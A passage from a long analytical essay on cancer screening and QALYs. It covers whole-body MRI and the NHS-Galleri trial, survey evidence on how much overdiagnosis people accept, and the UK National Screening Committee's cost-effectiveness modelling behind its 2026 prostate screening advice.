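Some professional objections concern the health system rather than the buyer. In RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks*, Manjiri Dighe, a radiologist in Seattle, says that insurers pay for the follow-up and that these patients may take appointments from people who need an MRI for cancer treatment. These effects could justify a public policy against the scans even if each buyer benefited. The Netherlands does not allow them for screening healthy people. Weill Cornell, a medical college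 in New York, offers them, and its radiologist Preethi Guniganti argues that patients will have the scans anyway and are better off at a hospital that has specialists and the patients' earlier images.

Prenuvo's doctors defend the scans by citing how much cancer they find. *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI* (Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides, 2025) compares the scans' detection rate of 1.6–2.2% with 0.4–0.5% for a mammogram and about 1% for a lung scan of heavy smokers. But a higher rate is a benefit only if finding the cancers helps the patients. The Korean thyroid programme also had a high detection rate, but finding those cancers did little to help patients.

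### The nearest trial evidence

The closest randomised evidence concerns a blood test for many kinds of cancer. The NHS-Galleri trial in England assigned about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 to usual screening, either alone or with three annual blood tests. It failed in its main aim of reducing diagnoses of late-stage cancer (stages III and IV). According to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026), the rate was 3% higher in the tested group, with an interval from 8% lower to 14% higher. NHS-Galleri also reports fewer diagnoses of the most advanced cancers in the tested group, so some patients may yet live longer.

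The result is a reason for caution about estimates like Alexander's, although an MRI scan could do better or worse than a blood test. Kierans and colleagues made a similar calculation for a $1,000 scan with $300 of follow-up per person, and found that it would cost less than $100,000 per QALY if it caught about 3.3 cancers per 1,000 people early enough to help. They took the benefit of 3.83 QALYs per cancer from a study of multi-cancer blood tests, and warn that MRI may achieve less because the tumours it shows are usually larger. They also appear to deduct nothing for anxiety or side effects. If they deducted Alexander's 7 QALYs, the scan would have to help about five people per 1,000.

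Prenuvo is running a study called Hercules, in which it plans to scan up to 100,000 people. FindATrial's *Using whole-body MRI to identify significant health issues in the general population* explains that the study is observational. It can show how many cancers the scans find, but without a randomly chosen unscanned group it cannot reliably show whether scanning helps people live longer. Prasad wants a trial that randomly assigns 250,000 people to have a scan or not and counts deaths from every cause. Guniganti told RSNA that radiologists lack the resources for a trial with even 10,000 scans.

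## What people choose when length and quality of life conflict

A woman could know all the evidence about a scan or a mammogram and still not want the option with the most expected QALYs. Researchers have studied how often people's preferences differ from QALY totals by asking them to choose between longer lives and healthier ones, and between screening programmes with different benefits and harms.

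### How the length of an illness affects its weight

A QALY calculation gives a state of health the same weight however long it lasts. *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles* (Tsuchiya and Dolan, 2005) reviewed 20 studies that tested this and other assumptions. Most used students or patients, and many had fewer than 100 participants.

In 1981 McNeil and colleagues asked 37 volunteers (25 executives and 12 firefighters) about losing the power of speech, which can happen after surgery for throat cancer. On average they would accept a 14% risk of death to keep their voice, which gives life without speech a weight of 0.86. At that weight, surgery that removes a patient's voice is worthwhile only if it lengthens life by more than about 16%. But no volunteer would accept any risk of death if they had less than five years to live. This implies a weight of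 1, so they should then want the surgery for any gain in survival.

The volunteers did not have cancer, and people who have lost their voice might mind it less. But Miyamoto and Eraker found a similar pattern among 64 hospital patients. About a quarter would not give up any time for better health when they had less than a year to live, but would when they had longer, so they were not giving survival absolute priority. They may have needed a minimum amount of time for something important. Or the amounts may have seemed too small to consider, since a person with a quality weight of 0.95 should give up six months of a ten-year life but only nine days of a six-month one.

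Refusals of this kind matter little for screening, because people with so little time left would rarely live long enough to benefit from it.

In very bad health states, some people would rather die than live beyond a certain length of time, which researchers call the maximal endurable time. Sutherland and colleagues studied 20 health professionals and found this preference in up to 75% of them, depending on the state.

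Some answers of this kind contradict each other. Stalmeier and colleagues asked 86 female students about living with breast cancer that had spread, and 58% preferred living with it for 25 years to living with it for 50. But when asked how many healthy years each future was worth, about three-quarters of those who preferred 25 years gave it a lower value than 50. One explanation is that people simply double their answer when the number of years doubles. If so, some people who seem to trade a constant proportion of their lives, as the QALY formula requires, may only be scaling their answers and not reporting what they prefer.

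The QALY formula gives a health state the same weight however long it lasts, and people's average choices fit this better than their individual choices do. In a study of more than 500 patients with gallstones, the average trade-off was about the same for 12 months as for 12 years. In a study of 172 students, weights from time trade-offs did not differ between 10 and 30 years, but weights from standard gambles were higher for 10 years. Other researchers found that weights fell the longer a health state lasted.

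Tsuchiya and Dolan conclude that the formula represents average preferences much better than individual ones. Suppose that when an illness lasts longer, one woman's weight for it falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and another's rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The average is 0.8 for both durations, which may be good enough for a committee but is wrong for both women. However, many of the individual differences follow no clear pattern, so some could be random errors in answering difficult questions. If so, a single answer is an unreliable guide even to the preferences of the woman who gave it.

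### Whether the order of events matters

Bleichrodt expected most people to prefer one good year and one bad year to an equal chance of two good years or two bad ones. Spencer gave 29 members of the public a similar choice, using ten-year futures. Fifteen preferred the mixture, 13 preferred the gamble and one was indifferent. A QALY maximiser would be indifferent, so 28 of the 29 departed from QALY maximisation, but they split almost evenly between the two options instead of mostly preferring the mixture, as Bleichrodt expected.

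Krabbe and Bonsel asked 104 students to value ten-year futures in which the best years came either first or last. About two-thirds gave answers that fit the QALY formula if they discounted future years at 5% a year. Most of the others preferred the best years to come last.

In a study from Tsuchiya and Dolan's review that is particularly relevant to screening, Richardson and colleagues asked 63 women without breast cancer to value three health states connected with the disease, and then a future in which they went through all three, from best to worst, before dying. The values of the separate states added up to 30–50% more QALYs than the value the women gave the whole future. The researchers suggest that "the knowledge of future death casts a shadow" over the earlier years. If they are right, QALY sums overvalue the time between a diagnosis and a death that treatment fails to prevent, a period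 that screening often lengthens.

Kuppermann and colleagues interviewed 121 pregnant women about sequences of events that began with a prenatal test and could include a miscarriage. The sums of the separate weights again tended to be higher than the women's values for whole sequences, even for one that did not get steadily worse. Adding up weights this way may therefore make a course of tests and treatment look better than it does to the people who might go through it.

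Still, most people's choices meet a simpler condition. If two futures are the same for some period, changing that period in the same way in both should not change which future a person prefers. Treadwell found that the choices of 163 psychology students met this condition in 36 of 42 comparisons. In a later study, about two-thirds of 67 patients with hepatitis C met it. But some of these patients said they chose as they did because they wanted to get bad periods over with or to be fairly well before they died, and QALYs account for neither reason.

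### How much overdiagnosis people accept

Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues surveyed 1,000 British adults for *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening* (2015). They described a group of 1,000 people, of whom 50 would get a cancer and ten would die of it without screening. After reading about treatment and its side effects, respondents gave the largest number of overdiagnoses they would accept if screening prevented one or five of the ten deaths.

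For every 1,000 people screened for breast cancer, the median respondent would accept 150 overdiagnoses to prevent one death and 314 to prevent five. Between 4% and 7% of respondents would accept none, depending on the cancer and the benefit, while 7–14% would accept overdiagnosis of all 1,000. Accepting all 1,000 makes no sense, because anyone whose death screening prevents had a dangerous cancer and so was not overdiagnosed.

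A QALY maximiser would accept five times as many overdiagnoses to prevent five times as many deaths, but the median number that respondents accepted only doubled. The answers also depend on the form of the question. Van den Bruel and colleagues compare their results with an earlier online survey that capped answers at 100 and offered mostly low numbers to choose from, where the median was one overdiagnosis per life saved.

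Stiggelbout, Copp and colleagues (2020), in *Women’s Acceptance of Overdetection in Breast Cancer Screening*, asked 803 Dutch and Australian women to choose between two pictures, one showing outcomes with screening and the other without. In the pictures, 19 women in 1,000 died of breast cancer without screening and 14 died with it. The number of overdiagnoses from screening ranged from 0 to 30. About half of the women chose screening even when it led to 30 overdiagnoses, or six for each death prevented. Critics disputed the estimates of overdiagnosis. Hersch, Copp and colleagues (2020) replied in *Authors’ response* that they had used a wide range because published estimates differ.

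Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024) reviewed 82 studies in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* and concluded that most women would probably accept up to six overdiagnoses per death prevented. French women were less tolerant in Sicsic et al.'s survey, *Women's benefits and harms trade offs*. Fewer than half would accept ten overdiagnoses per death prevented, although the average number accepted was about 14 because some women would accept many more.

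In the newest large study, *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a discrete choice experiment in which 1,018 British adults chose nine times between two screening programmes and no screening. The programmes differed in how many cancers and deaths they prevented and in how many overdiagnoses, false positives and false negatives (clear results for people who have cancer) they caused. The estimated effects imply that, for participants recruited through a healthcare research website, preventing one more death could make up for about 25 more overdiagnoses. For a more general sample, the figure was about 45.

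We can compare these studies by assuming, as before, that preventing a death gains 15 QALYs. Someone who accepts at most 150 overdiagnoses per death prevented then treats each overdiagnosis as equivalent to losing 0.1 QALYs, or 37 days of full health.

| Survey | Overdiagnoses accepted per death prevented | Implied loss from each, in full health |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey with answers limited to 100 | 1 | 15 years |
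| Sicsic et al., average | 14 | 13 months |
| Dennison and colleagues, two samples | 25 and 45 | 7 months and 4 months |
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, breast, five deaths prevented | 63 | 3 months |
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, breast, one death prevented | 150 | 5 weeks |

If patients lose about 0.7 QALYs from surgery and the nine years after it, as the prostate models imply, a QALY maximiser would accept about 21. The survey results fall on both sides of this figure, so they do not show that people in general tolerate more or less overdiagnosis than a QALY maximiser would.

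Answers about false positives vary just as much. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 more false positives to save one life, and compares this with 48 in the survey by Sicsic et al. It also cites an American survey by Schwartz and colleagues in which 63% of women thought 500 or more false positives per life saved was reasonable and 37% would accept 10,000. On the same assumption, women who would accept 10,000 must think a false positive is no worse than losing 13 hours of healthy life. With Groeneweg and colleagues' figure of 14 days, the limit would be about 390 false positives.

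### Wanting a test that saves no lives

Many people seem to want screening regardless of what it achieves. In a 2012 survey that Dennison and colleagues cite, almost 90% of British respondents thought screening was almost always a good idea, and nearly half said they would have a test for an untreatable cancer.

In *A bias for action in cancer screening?* (2018), Scherer and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans and a group of online volunteers about an imaginary test that saved no lives. According to Dennison and colleagues, 293 of the 877 people who believed that the test saved no lives (33%) wanted it anyway. In Medical Xpress (2018), the researchers say that many people wanted information about their health to ease their anxiety and reassure them. They also say that people would rather have a useless test than none, but only a third of those who accepted that the test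 was useless wanted it.

Hodson's *Cancer screening and accessibility bias* reports another experiment in which people largely ignored data about screening. Dennison and colleagues' results were more mixed. They divided each sample into three groups of people with similar preferences. About two-thirds of people were in a group that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths and caused 16 overdiagnoses, 350 false positives and 25 false negatives per 1,000 people. Another quarter weighed benefits against harms and would probably refuse such a programme.

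The results also give a rough estimate of how much people value screening apart from the outcomes in the survey. People in the sample from the healthcare website valued being screened as much as preventing another 3.7 deaths per 1,000 people, while those in the general sample valued it as much as preventing another 1.6. This preference could reflect reassurance, trust in the health service or a dislike of doing nothing.

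Real decisions seem to depend even more on things the survey left out. Dennison and colleagues' model predicted that between 9% and 50% of people would accept a programme with the benefits and harms of British breast screening, but about 70% of invited women attend it. Most respondents also found the choices difficult.

Being screened does not necessarily make people more critical of screening. In interviews for *Women's experiences of age‐related discontinuation from mammography screening*, researchers told older women that the harms of mammograms increase with age and the benefits decrease. The women did not dispute this, but they all assumed that the benefits outweighed the harms, however large the harms were. Four of them spoke well of screening even though they had had false positives.

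### Telling women about overdiagnosis

Better information might change these preferences. The best test of this is an Australian trial by Hersch, Barratt and colleagues, reported in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*. The researchers randomly assigned 879 women aged 48 to 50 to one of two decision aids, which are guides to the options and their likely results. Both covered deaths prevented and false positives, but only one explained overdiagnosis. The table shows the results about three weeks later.

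| Result | With overdiagnosis explained | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 29% | 17% |
| Positive attitude to screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to be screened | 74% | 87% |
| Made an informed choice | 24% | 15% |

Hersch and colleagues counted a choice as informed if a woman knew enough about screening and her intention matched her attitude to it. Because they assigned the guides at random, the explanation probably caused the fall in intentions to be screened.

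But it did not change how many women were screened. *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening*, a follow-up of the same trial, found that after two years 55.1% of the women who had read about overdiagnosis had been screened, compared with 56.0% of the others. The first group still understood screening better, so forgetting does not explain this. In an Italian trial, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, an online guide raised awareness of overdiagnosis from 25% to 38%, but 84% of the women who used it attended screening, compared with 83% of those who saw a standard brochure.

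A larger French trial did find a small effect. Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues (2016), in *Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate*, sent about 8,000 women a 12-page guide with their invitation and a similar number the usual leaflet. Attendance was 40.3% with the guide and 42.1% without it. The guide did not include the latest evidence on overdiagnosis, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of explaining it. Attendance fell more among women with lower incomes, and the researchers suspect some of them found the guide hard to understand. If so, part of the fall may be due to confusion rather than informed preferences.

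Information seems to matter more for prostate screening. In nine studies covered by *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, a review of trials, decision aids reduced the number of men choosing a PSA test by 13%. This may be because the test's benefits and harms are closer to equal for many men, so a small change in beliefs can change their choice.

After Stiggelbout and colleagues explained overdiagnosis to women, only a third picked the correct description of it from two, and most of the others chose the description of a false positive. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports that some women become defensive when they hear about overdiagnosis, or mistrust the researchers' motives. Members of the public who helped Dennison and colleagues design their survey recommended leaving out the harms altogether.

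### Which preferences survive better information

If these preferences show what is good for people, a person who accepts 150 overdiagnoses per death prevented may be right to have a test that a QALY maximiser would refuse. If the preferences are mistaken, her informed preference might agree with the QALY total. On an informed-preference account, an answer should count for little if it rests on a false belief or would change with the wording of the question.

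By this standard, the surveys of accepted overdiagnosis are poor evidence against QALY maximisation. Different questions produced medians of 1 and 150, and many respondents probably confused overdiagnosis with false positives. Women who understood overdiagnosis were also less willing to accept it. When the treatment was a mastectomy, 37% of those who identified it correctly would accept six overdiagnoses per death prevented, compared with 52% of those who mistook it for a false positive. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the Australian trial also suggests that understanding overdiagnosis makes women less keen on screening.

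Stiggelbout and colleagues' other results suggest that many women were not weighing benefits against harms at all. How much overdiagnosis the women would tolerate had almost no connection with their perceived risk of breast cancer, even though a woman who thinks her risk is high has more to gain from screening and so should tolerate more. The women's answers depended more on what they thought other people expected of them and on how much they would regret declining screening.

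Avoiding regret can still be a good reason to attend screening. A woman who declines and later develops breast cancer may blame herself for years, which a hedonist would count as a harm. On an informed-preference account, it matters whether she would still blame herself if she understood that declining had been a reasonable choice.

The general wish to be screened is more robust than the overdiagnosis figures. Nearly three-quarters of the Australian women still intended to attend after reading about overdiagnosis. But only 29% of them had adequate knowledge by the researchers' standard, so the trial does not show that most women would want screening if they fully understood it. The equal attendance two years later does not show this either, because some women may have reconsidered and decided they wanted the test, while others may simply have followed a doctor's advice.

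Scherer and colleagues' finding is harder to dismiss as ignorance, because the 33% includes only people who accepted that the test saved no lives. Whether wanting such a test is a mistake depends on what they hoped to get from it. We can use the harms in Dennison and colleagues' useless programme to estimate how much healthy life people would give up for reassurance. If people lose 14 days in full health for each false positive and 0.7 QALYs for each overdiagnosis, the average loss is about nine healthy days per person over a lifetime of screening. Someone who worries a lot about cancer might reasonably accept that loss for years of reassurance. She would have less reason to if she knew that 25 people in every 1,000 would get false reassurance, and that a false alarm might make her more anxious.

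Preferences about the order of events also have a good claim to be respected. The hepatitis patients who wanted to get bad periods over with, or to be well near the end, were not making a factual mistake. Their reasons are a better objection to QALY maximisation than most of the answers about overdiagnosis. But most people in those studies made choices that fit the QALY formula, so the objection applies only to some individuals.

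Sinclair (2018), in *Discrimination and Fairness in QALY-Based Healthcare Allocation*, argues that health services should judge benefit through careful deliberation, usually by patients with the condition, unless there is reason to doubt that their preferences are reliable. A similar approach makes sense for an individual woman's choice about screening. If she wants a mammogram because she thinks an overdiagnosed cancer is a false alarm that doctors soon clear up, she should reconsider. Her preference deserves much more weight if she understands overdiagnosis and still wants the test.

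Women who understand overdiagnosis can also decide against screening. For *Decisions to decline breast screening and/or breast cancer treatment*, Jeffers, Pilnick and Armstrong (2024) interviewed 20 British women who had refused screening, further tests or treatment because of overdiagnosis. Pillay and colleagues found that preferences varied most among women in their forties. When researchers described a fairly small net benefit, most women of that age may not have thought it worth the harms, while a large majority of women in their fifties may still have preferred screening. Pillay and colleagues rate this evidence as low certainty. If informed women do differ this much, the better choice about screening could differ between two women with the same risk of cancer.

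## How screening committees use QALYs

Two people with the same risk of cancer can reasonably make different choices about a test, but a screening committee has to decide whether to invite both. It must also consider cost, because the health service could spend the money on other patients. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026) is an example of how QALYs enter such a decision. The committee advised against inviting all men for PSA tests and recommended regular tests only for a small group at high genetic risk.

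### The Sheffield model

The committee relied on a microsimulation from the Sheffield Centre for Health and Related Research. The version it put out for public consultation is *Cost-effectiveness of Prostate Cancer Screening for Men of Average and High Risk* (Rayner, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025). An update with the same title (Rayner, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes account of the consultation comments.

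In the model, a man's cancer moves through four stages. Screening can help him only by finding the cancer at an earlier stage, when it is less likely to kill him. A man with a high PSA level has an MRI scan and then, if necessary, a biopsy. The modellers assumed that 36% of invited men would have the PSA test, as in the British CAP trial. They compared screening with current care, in which some healthy men ask their doctors for the test.

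The quality weights come from a 2024 survey of English cancer patients, who filled in the EQ-5D questionnaire 18 months after diagnosis. The modellers averaged the answers for each stage of prostate cancer and compared the averages with the scores of men of the same age without cancer. Every man diagnosed in the model loses the average amount for his stage, even if he is overdiagnosed. A biopsy causes a further, temporary loss.

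These weights have an advantage over those many earlier models borrowed from a single 2012 study, because they describe recent patients in the country where the programme would run. But they still rely on EQ-5D. The UK National Screening Committee says that erectile problems and incontinence "will be included within EQ-5D". The Norwegian study is a reason to doubt this, because EQ-5D barely registered these problems there. When Rayner and colleagues cut the weights for every stage by 20% as a hypothetical test, screening looked much worse.

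### Putting a price on a QALY

The modellers judged each screening schedule by its net monetary benefit:

Net monetary benefit = (QALYs gained × £20,000) − extra cost

The £20,000 is the most the committee considers reasonable to pay for one QALY. A schedule is cost-effective if its net monetary benefit is above zero. For example, a single PSA test for Black men at 48 gained an average of 0.0015 QALYs and cost £36. The gain is worth £30, so the net monetary benefit is about −£6, or −£5 using unrounded figures.

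The test's price is a rough measure of what patients outside the model would lose. If the health service can gain one QALY elsewhere for £20,000, spending £36 on this test means giving up 0.0018 QALYs for other people, which is more than the 0.0015 gained from the test.

The committee chose £20,000 because it is the usual figure for screening tests in Britain, and because predictions about screening are less certain than those about treatment. The test at 48 narrowly fails at £20,000 but would pass at £30,000, the top of the range that Rayner and colleagues give for NICE. They also mention evidence that the right figure is nearer £15,000, at which the test would fail by more.

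The table shows some results from the updated model. The averages include men who never have the test.

| Group and schedule | Extra cost per man | QALYs gained per man | Equivalent in full health | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, once at 48 | £36 | 0.0015 | 13 hours | −£5 |
| Black men, once at 58 | £60 | 0.0021 | 18 hours | −£17 |
| Black men, every two years from 45 to 61 | £402 | 0.0087 | 3 days | −£228 |
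| Men with BRCA2 variants, every two years from 45 to 61 | £273 | 0.0147 | 5 days | £20 |
| Men with BRCA2 variants, every year from 45 to 61 | £403 | 0.0144 | 5 days | −£114 |

### Tests that fail on cost but gain QALYs

Screening fails the cost test in the first three rows, even though the men gain QALYs on average. A man who pays nothing for the test and wants to maximise his own QALYs should accept it, while a health service that wants to maximise everyone's QALYs should not offer it. Both are reasoning correctly, but the man's calculation leaves out the patients who would otherwise benefit from the £36.

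The same thing happened in the consultation version for men in general. Rayner and colleagues found that a single test before the age of 70 increased QALYs, by at most about three days per man. The net monetary benefit was £11 at age 60, −£31 at 65 and −£71 at 68. A test at 70 or 72 still lengthened life slightly on average but did not increase QALYs, so those were the only ages at which, on the model's estimates, a QALY maximiser would have no reason to be tested.

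After the update, every schedule for men at average risk had a negative net monetary benefit, which could happen whether the men gained or lost QALYs. The results for Black men are some guide, because the modellers now assumed that Black men's cancers are more common than other men's but no more aggressive. Their average QALYs rose under all 15 schedules. But plausible results for a single test at 58 ranged from a loss of 0.0013 QALYs to a gain of 0.0046, so the test could still do slight harm on balance.

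The committee's final advice is that screening the general population is "likely to cause more harm than good". The average QALY results do not support this for men under 70, but they do support the committee's narrower statement that screening did not do more good than harm at a reasonable cost. The stronger claim could still be true if EQ-5D misses much of the harm of treatment. That harm would be considerable, since an estimated half of the cancers found by a test at 60 are overdiagnosed, according to the consultation version.

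That version also estimated the effect of inviting all 58-year-old men in England, about 396,000, for screening and inviting them again at 60. Over 15 years, screening would lead to 4,618 more cancer diagnoses and prevent between 153 and 240 deaths from prostate cancer. That is 19 to 30 extra diagnoses for each death prevented, compared with about 12 in the European trial after 23 years. Part of the difference arises because 15 years is too short to see all the benefit.

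The choice of discount rate affected the results as much as anything about the disease. The base case discounts both health and money at 3.5% a year. Under the Treasury's rules, which discount health at only 1.5%, every schedule that the modellers retested for the general population was cost-effective, even at a threshold of £15,000 per QALY, but none was when they discounted health at 5%. If Broome is right that good counts equally at every time of life, the base case undervalues screening. A man would then have a reason to think better of the test, but the health service would also have to revalue the distant benefits of everything else it could buy.

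### Why men with BRCA2 variants are different

BRCA2 is a gene that helps repair damaged DNA. Men who inherit a faulty version are more likely to get prostate cancer, and to get it young and in an aggressive form. They suffer the same side effects from treatment as other men, but more of them need it.

The draft recommendation covered men with variants of BRCA2 or a related gene, BRCA1. During the consultation, experts sent evidence that BRCA1 variants do not raise the risk, so the modellers separated the two groups. Screening men with BRCA1 variants was not cost-effective at any age.

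For BRCA2, cost-effectiveness depended on how much the variant raises a man's risk. With an estimate from a biobank, which recruits volunteers from the general public, testing every two years from age 45 to 61 had a net monetary benefit of −£72 and a 32% chance of being cost-effective. With a higher estimate from a review of earlier studies, and everything else the same, the figures were £17 and 73%. Geneticists advised the committee that the higher estimate suits men whose relatives have had cancer. The committee therefore limited its recommendation to men with both a BRCA2 variant and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer.

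This is a sensible use of the model, but a firm recommendation might make the case for the programme seem stronger than it is. The modellers had no separate data on how long men with BRCA2 variants survive or how treatment affects their quality of life, so they used figures for other patients.

Ministers in England have agreed to introduce the programme, according to the government's *Equality impact assessment* (2026). The government is also paying to keep the model open for three more years so that the modellers can add new evidence (UK National Screening Committee's *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026)). Some of that evidence may come from TRANSFORM, a large British trial of newer ways to screen for prostate cancer. Prostate Cancer UK's *NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening for men with BRCA2 variant* reports that the trial has received an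 extra £18 million of public money.

### What the public said

The committee received 974 responses to its draft, 895 of them from members of the public. Overall, 834 respondents disagreed with the draft, 41 agreed, 30 had mixed views and the rest took no direct position. Many opponents said that an early diagnosis had saved their lives or a relative's. Some argued that survival was worth the side effects of treatment.

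These stories are weak evidence about how often screening saves lives. The *Equality impact assessment* estimates that if 1,000 men are offered screening, doctors will diagnose 28 with prostate cancer. Two may live longer as a result, up to 20 will be overdiagnosed, and 12 of those will have treatment they did not need. Most men who believe that screening saved them are therefore probably wrong, although no individual man can find out whether it saved him.

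The argument that screening's harms are acceptable is better than the stories behind it. The government's figures imply six needless treatments for each life extended. Suppose each extended life gains eight healthy years, roughly the figure in the model by Wever and colleagues, and each needless treatment loses 0.7 QALYs, as in other prostate models. Among 1,000 men, two extended lives would then gain 16 QALYs, and 12 needless treatments would lose 8.4. This leaves out false positives and the side effects of necessary treatment, but it shows that a man can find the harms acceptable without giving survival absolute priority.

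The UK National Screening Committee accepts that one man may reasonably choose the test because he fears cancer more than its treatment, and that another may reasonably decline. But it argues that a national programme invites thousands of healthy men, so such a programme needs reliable evidence that they will benefit as a group. This distinction between allowing a test and promoting it is fair. A man over 50 can still act on his own preferences by asking his doctor for a PSA test, though the committee's advice may leave out men who would want the test but don't know they can ask.

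The model does not estimate how many men would want screening. Some respondents asked for research on whether most men would accept the risk of harm to avoid a late diagnosis, but the modellers treated public preferences about screening as outside their remit.

### The York critique

The charity Prostate Cancer Research (2026) paid for an independent review of the model by the York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC). The reviewers read the technical report, held workshops with clinicians and asked the Sheffield team to run extra scenarios. The concern they list first is that the model adds organised PSA testing to current practice instead of replacing it (YHEC, 2026).

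Current testing is haphazard. If an organised programme led doctors to test fewer men in their seventies, it would prevent some of the overdiagnosis that now happens, but the model would not count that benefit. The programme would achieve this only if doctors changed what they do. Responding to a report by the charity, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it wrong to assume that other testing would fall much. The expert also saw an ethical problem in refusing the test to older men who ask for it.

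Prostate Cancer Research's *Decision to deny prostate cancer screening based on flawed economic model* adds that the model underestimates the cost of treating advanced cancer, which may be about £127,000 per patient over a lifetime. If so, finding cancers earlier would save more money than the model estimates. The committee answered that the health service gets confidential discounts on the newest drugs, so calculations from list prices are likely to be too high. It also said the model leaves out the cost of setting up a programme, which makes screening look better than it should.

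The charity also argues that overdiagnosis does less harm than it used to. In the most recent British audit, 7% of men with low-risk cancer had surgery or radiotherapy, down from 16% in 2018–19. This is progress, but some men who start on active surveillance have treatment later. The committee cites a trial in which 61% of men switched from surveillance to surgery or radiotherapy over 15 years.

The Sheffield team accepted some criticisms. They lowered the price of an MRI scan from £316 to £214, assumed that every man offered a scan would have one, and replaced their survival figures for advanced cancer with 15-year results from the CAP trial. These changes made screening less cost-effective, so the changes that critics wanted did not all favour screening. The York reviewers' concern about current practice remains, because Rayner and colleagues could not separate men tested at their own request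 from men tested because of symptoms. They plan to try when they next adjust the model.

These criticisms are about how QALYs are calculated, not whether to use them. The charity thinks a better calculation would favour screening, and the men who said the side effects were worth accepting were questioning how much those effects should count.

### The American approach

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, grades preventive tests. In 2018 it gave PSA screening a C for men aged 55 to 69, which means the expected benefit is small and each man should decide with his doctor. It recommended against screening men aged 70 and over, a grade of D. The UK National Screening Committee reported in March 2026 that the Task Force was updating this advice.

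The Task Force does not consider cost when it grades a test, so it never had to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. That may explain part of why its advice differs from Britain's. The two countries' evidence on how much the test benefits men differs less than their advice does. In the consultation version of the Sheffield model, a single test stopped gaining QALYs at 70, the age at which the Task Force advises men to stop screening.

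American law also limits the use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute to fund research, but forbids it to use a cost per QALY as its threshold for recommending care. Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, may not use such a threshold to decide what it covers. Disability groups had objected that QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives. If a disability gives someone a quality weight of 0.6, ten more years of her life count as 6 QALYs, compared with 10 for a healthy person.

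This is a serious objection to using QALYs to choose between the two people. It does not apply to a disabled man deciding about a PSA test, because he is not competing with anyone. The law does not stop him from doing the calculation, or researchers from publishing the figures he would need.

A public body that avoids QALYs must still weigh the deaths screening prevents against the needless treatment it causes. The Task Force does this by judgement, which leaves more room for each man's own values but makes the reasoning harder to check than a model in which readers can change the weights.

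### Equal claims to life

The best-known objection to using QALYs to choose between people comes from the philosopher John Harris, in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). Harris accepts that one person might prefer a short healthy life to a longer one in discomfort, but he denies that doctors who can save only one of two people should therefore choose the one who will be healthier. He thinks both have an equal claim to be saved because both want to go on living. He adds that ranking patients by QALYs disadvantages some people twice, because they have the bad luck to be ill and then get lower priority for treatment that would save their lives.

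This objection only partly applies to screening all men of the same age. Before the test, nobody knows who will be saved and who will be treated needlessly, so each man faces the same gamble. If the gamble is good for each of them, inviting them all is much like letting each choose for himself. The argument fails once some men are known to be at higher risk, or once the money could go to patients with a different disease, because the health service is then choosing between people, as Harris says.

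Broome replies that fairness is separate from how much good a treatment does. On this view, Harris has shown that a health service should care about something besides benefit, but not that QALYs measure benefit wrongly. This seems right, so QALY maximisation is incomplete as a rule for a committee, though Harris's objection does not affect it as a rule for one person.

*QALY maximisation and people's preferences* (Dolan, Shaw and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies that asked people how to share healthcare between patients. People generally did not want only to maximise QALYs. They gave extra weight to patients with worse lifetime health and to those with dependants, and they wanted to reduce inequalities in health. They also valued each additional gain to the same patient less than the one before. The reviewers warn that it was often unclear what had influenced the answers.

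Giving extra weight to people with poor lifetime health favours prostate screening, because a man who dies of cancer at 65 is worse off than one who survives with incontinence. However, valuing each additional year less as a person's total gain grows counts against screening, because it gives many extra years to a few men.

Fairness is a practical issue for Black men, whose lifetime risk of a prostate cancer diagnosis is one in four, compared with one in eight for white men. The committee admits that screening trials have included too few Black men, which is one reason it could not recommend a programme for them. In the updated model, a single test at 48 cost about £23,500 per QALY and one at 58 about £28,200. If the committee gave extra value to a QALY for these men because of their worse prospects, the test at 48 would pass with roughly 20% more than the usual value and the test at 58 with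 roughly 40% more.

But the gain from screening only Black men is uncertain, and a programme that harmed them would not be fairer to them. The *Equality impact assessment* warns that if cancer is more common in Black men but no more aggressive, screening only them would give more of them side effects, perhaps without much improvement in survival. It is therefore fair to ask for better evidence, whatever it shows. At least one in ten men invited to the TRANSFORM screening trial will be Black.

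### Personal weights in public decisions

A man deciding for himself should use his own quality weights where he can. Warwick Heale, in *Individualised and personalised QALYs in exceptional treatment decisions* (2016), considers whether a health service could do something similar when a patient asks for a treatment it does not normally fund. An individualised QALY uses the results doctors expect for the particular patient instead of for the average patient. A personalised QALY also uses the patient's own view of how good or bad each state of health would be.

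The BRCA2 recommendation already applies the first idea to a group, because it depends on the men's higher risk. Applying the second idea to screening would lead to decisions like those in this table, which assumes that the test costs £100 and that three men have the same risk of cancer.

| How much the man minds side effects | QALYs gained by his own weights | Net monetary benefit | Public funding |
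|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 0.006 | £20 | Yes |
| An average amount | 0.004 | −£20 | No |
| A great deal | 0 | −£100 | No |

The argument for funding only the first man is that the health service would get more benefit for its money, with benefit judged by the patients themselves, and would respect what each man cares about.

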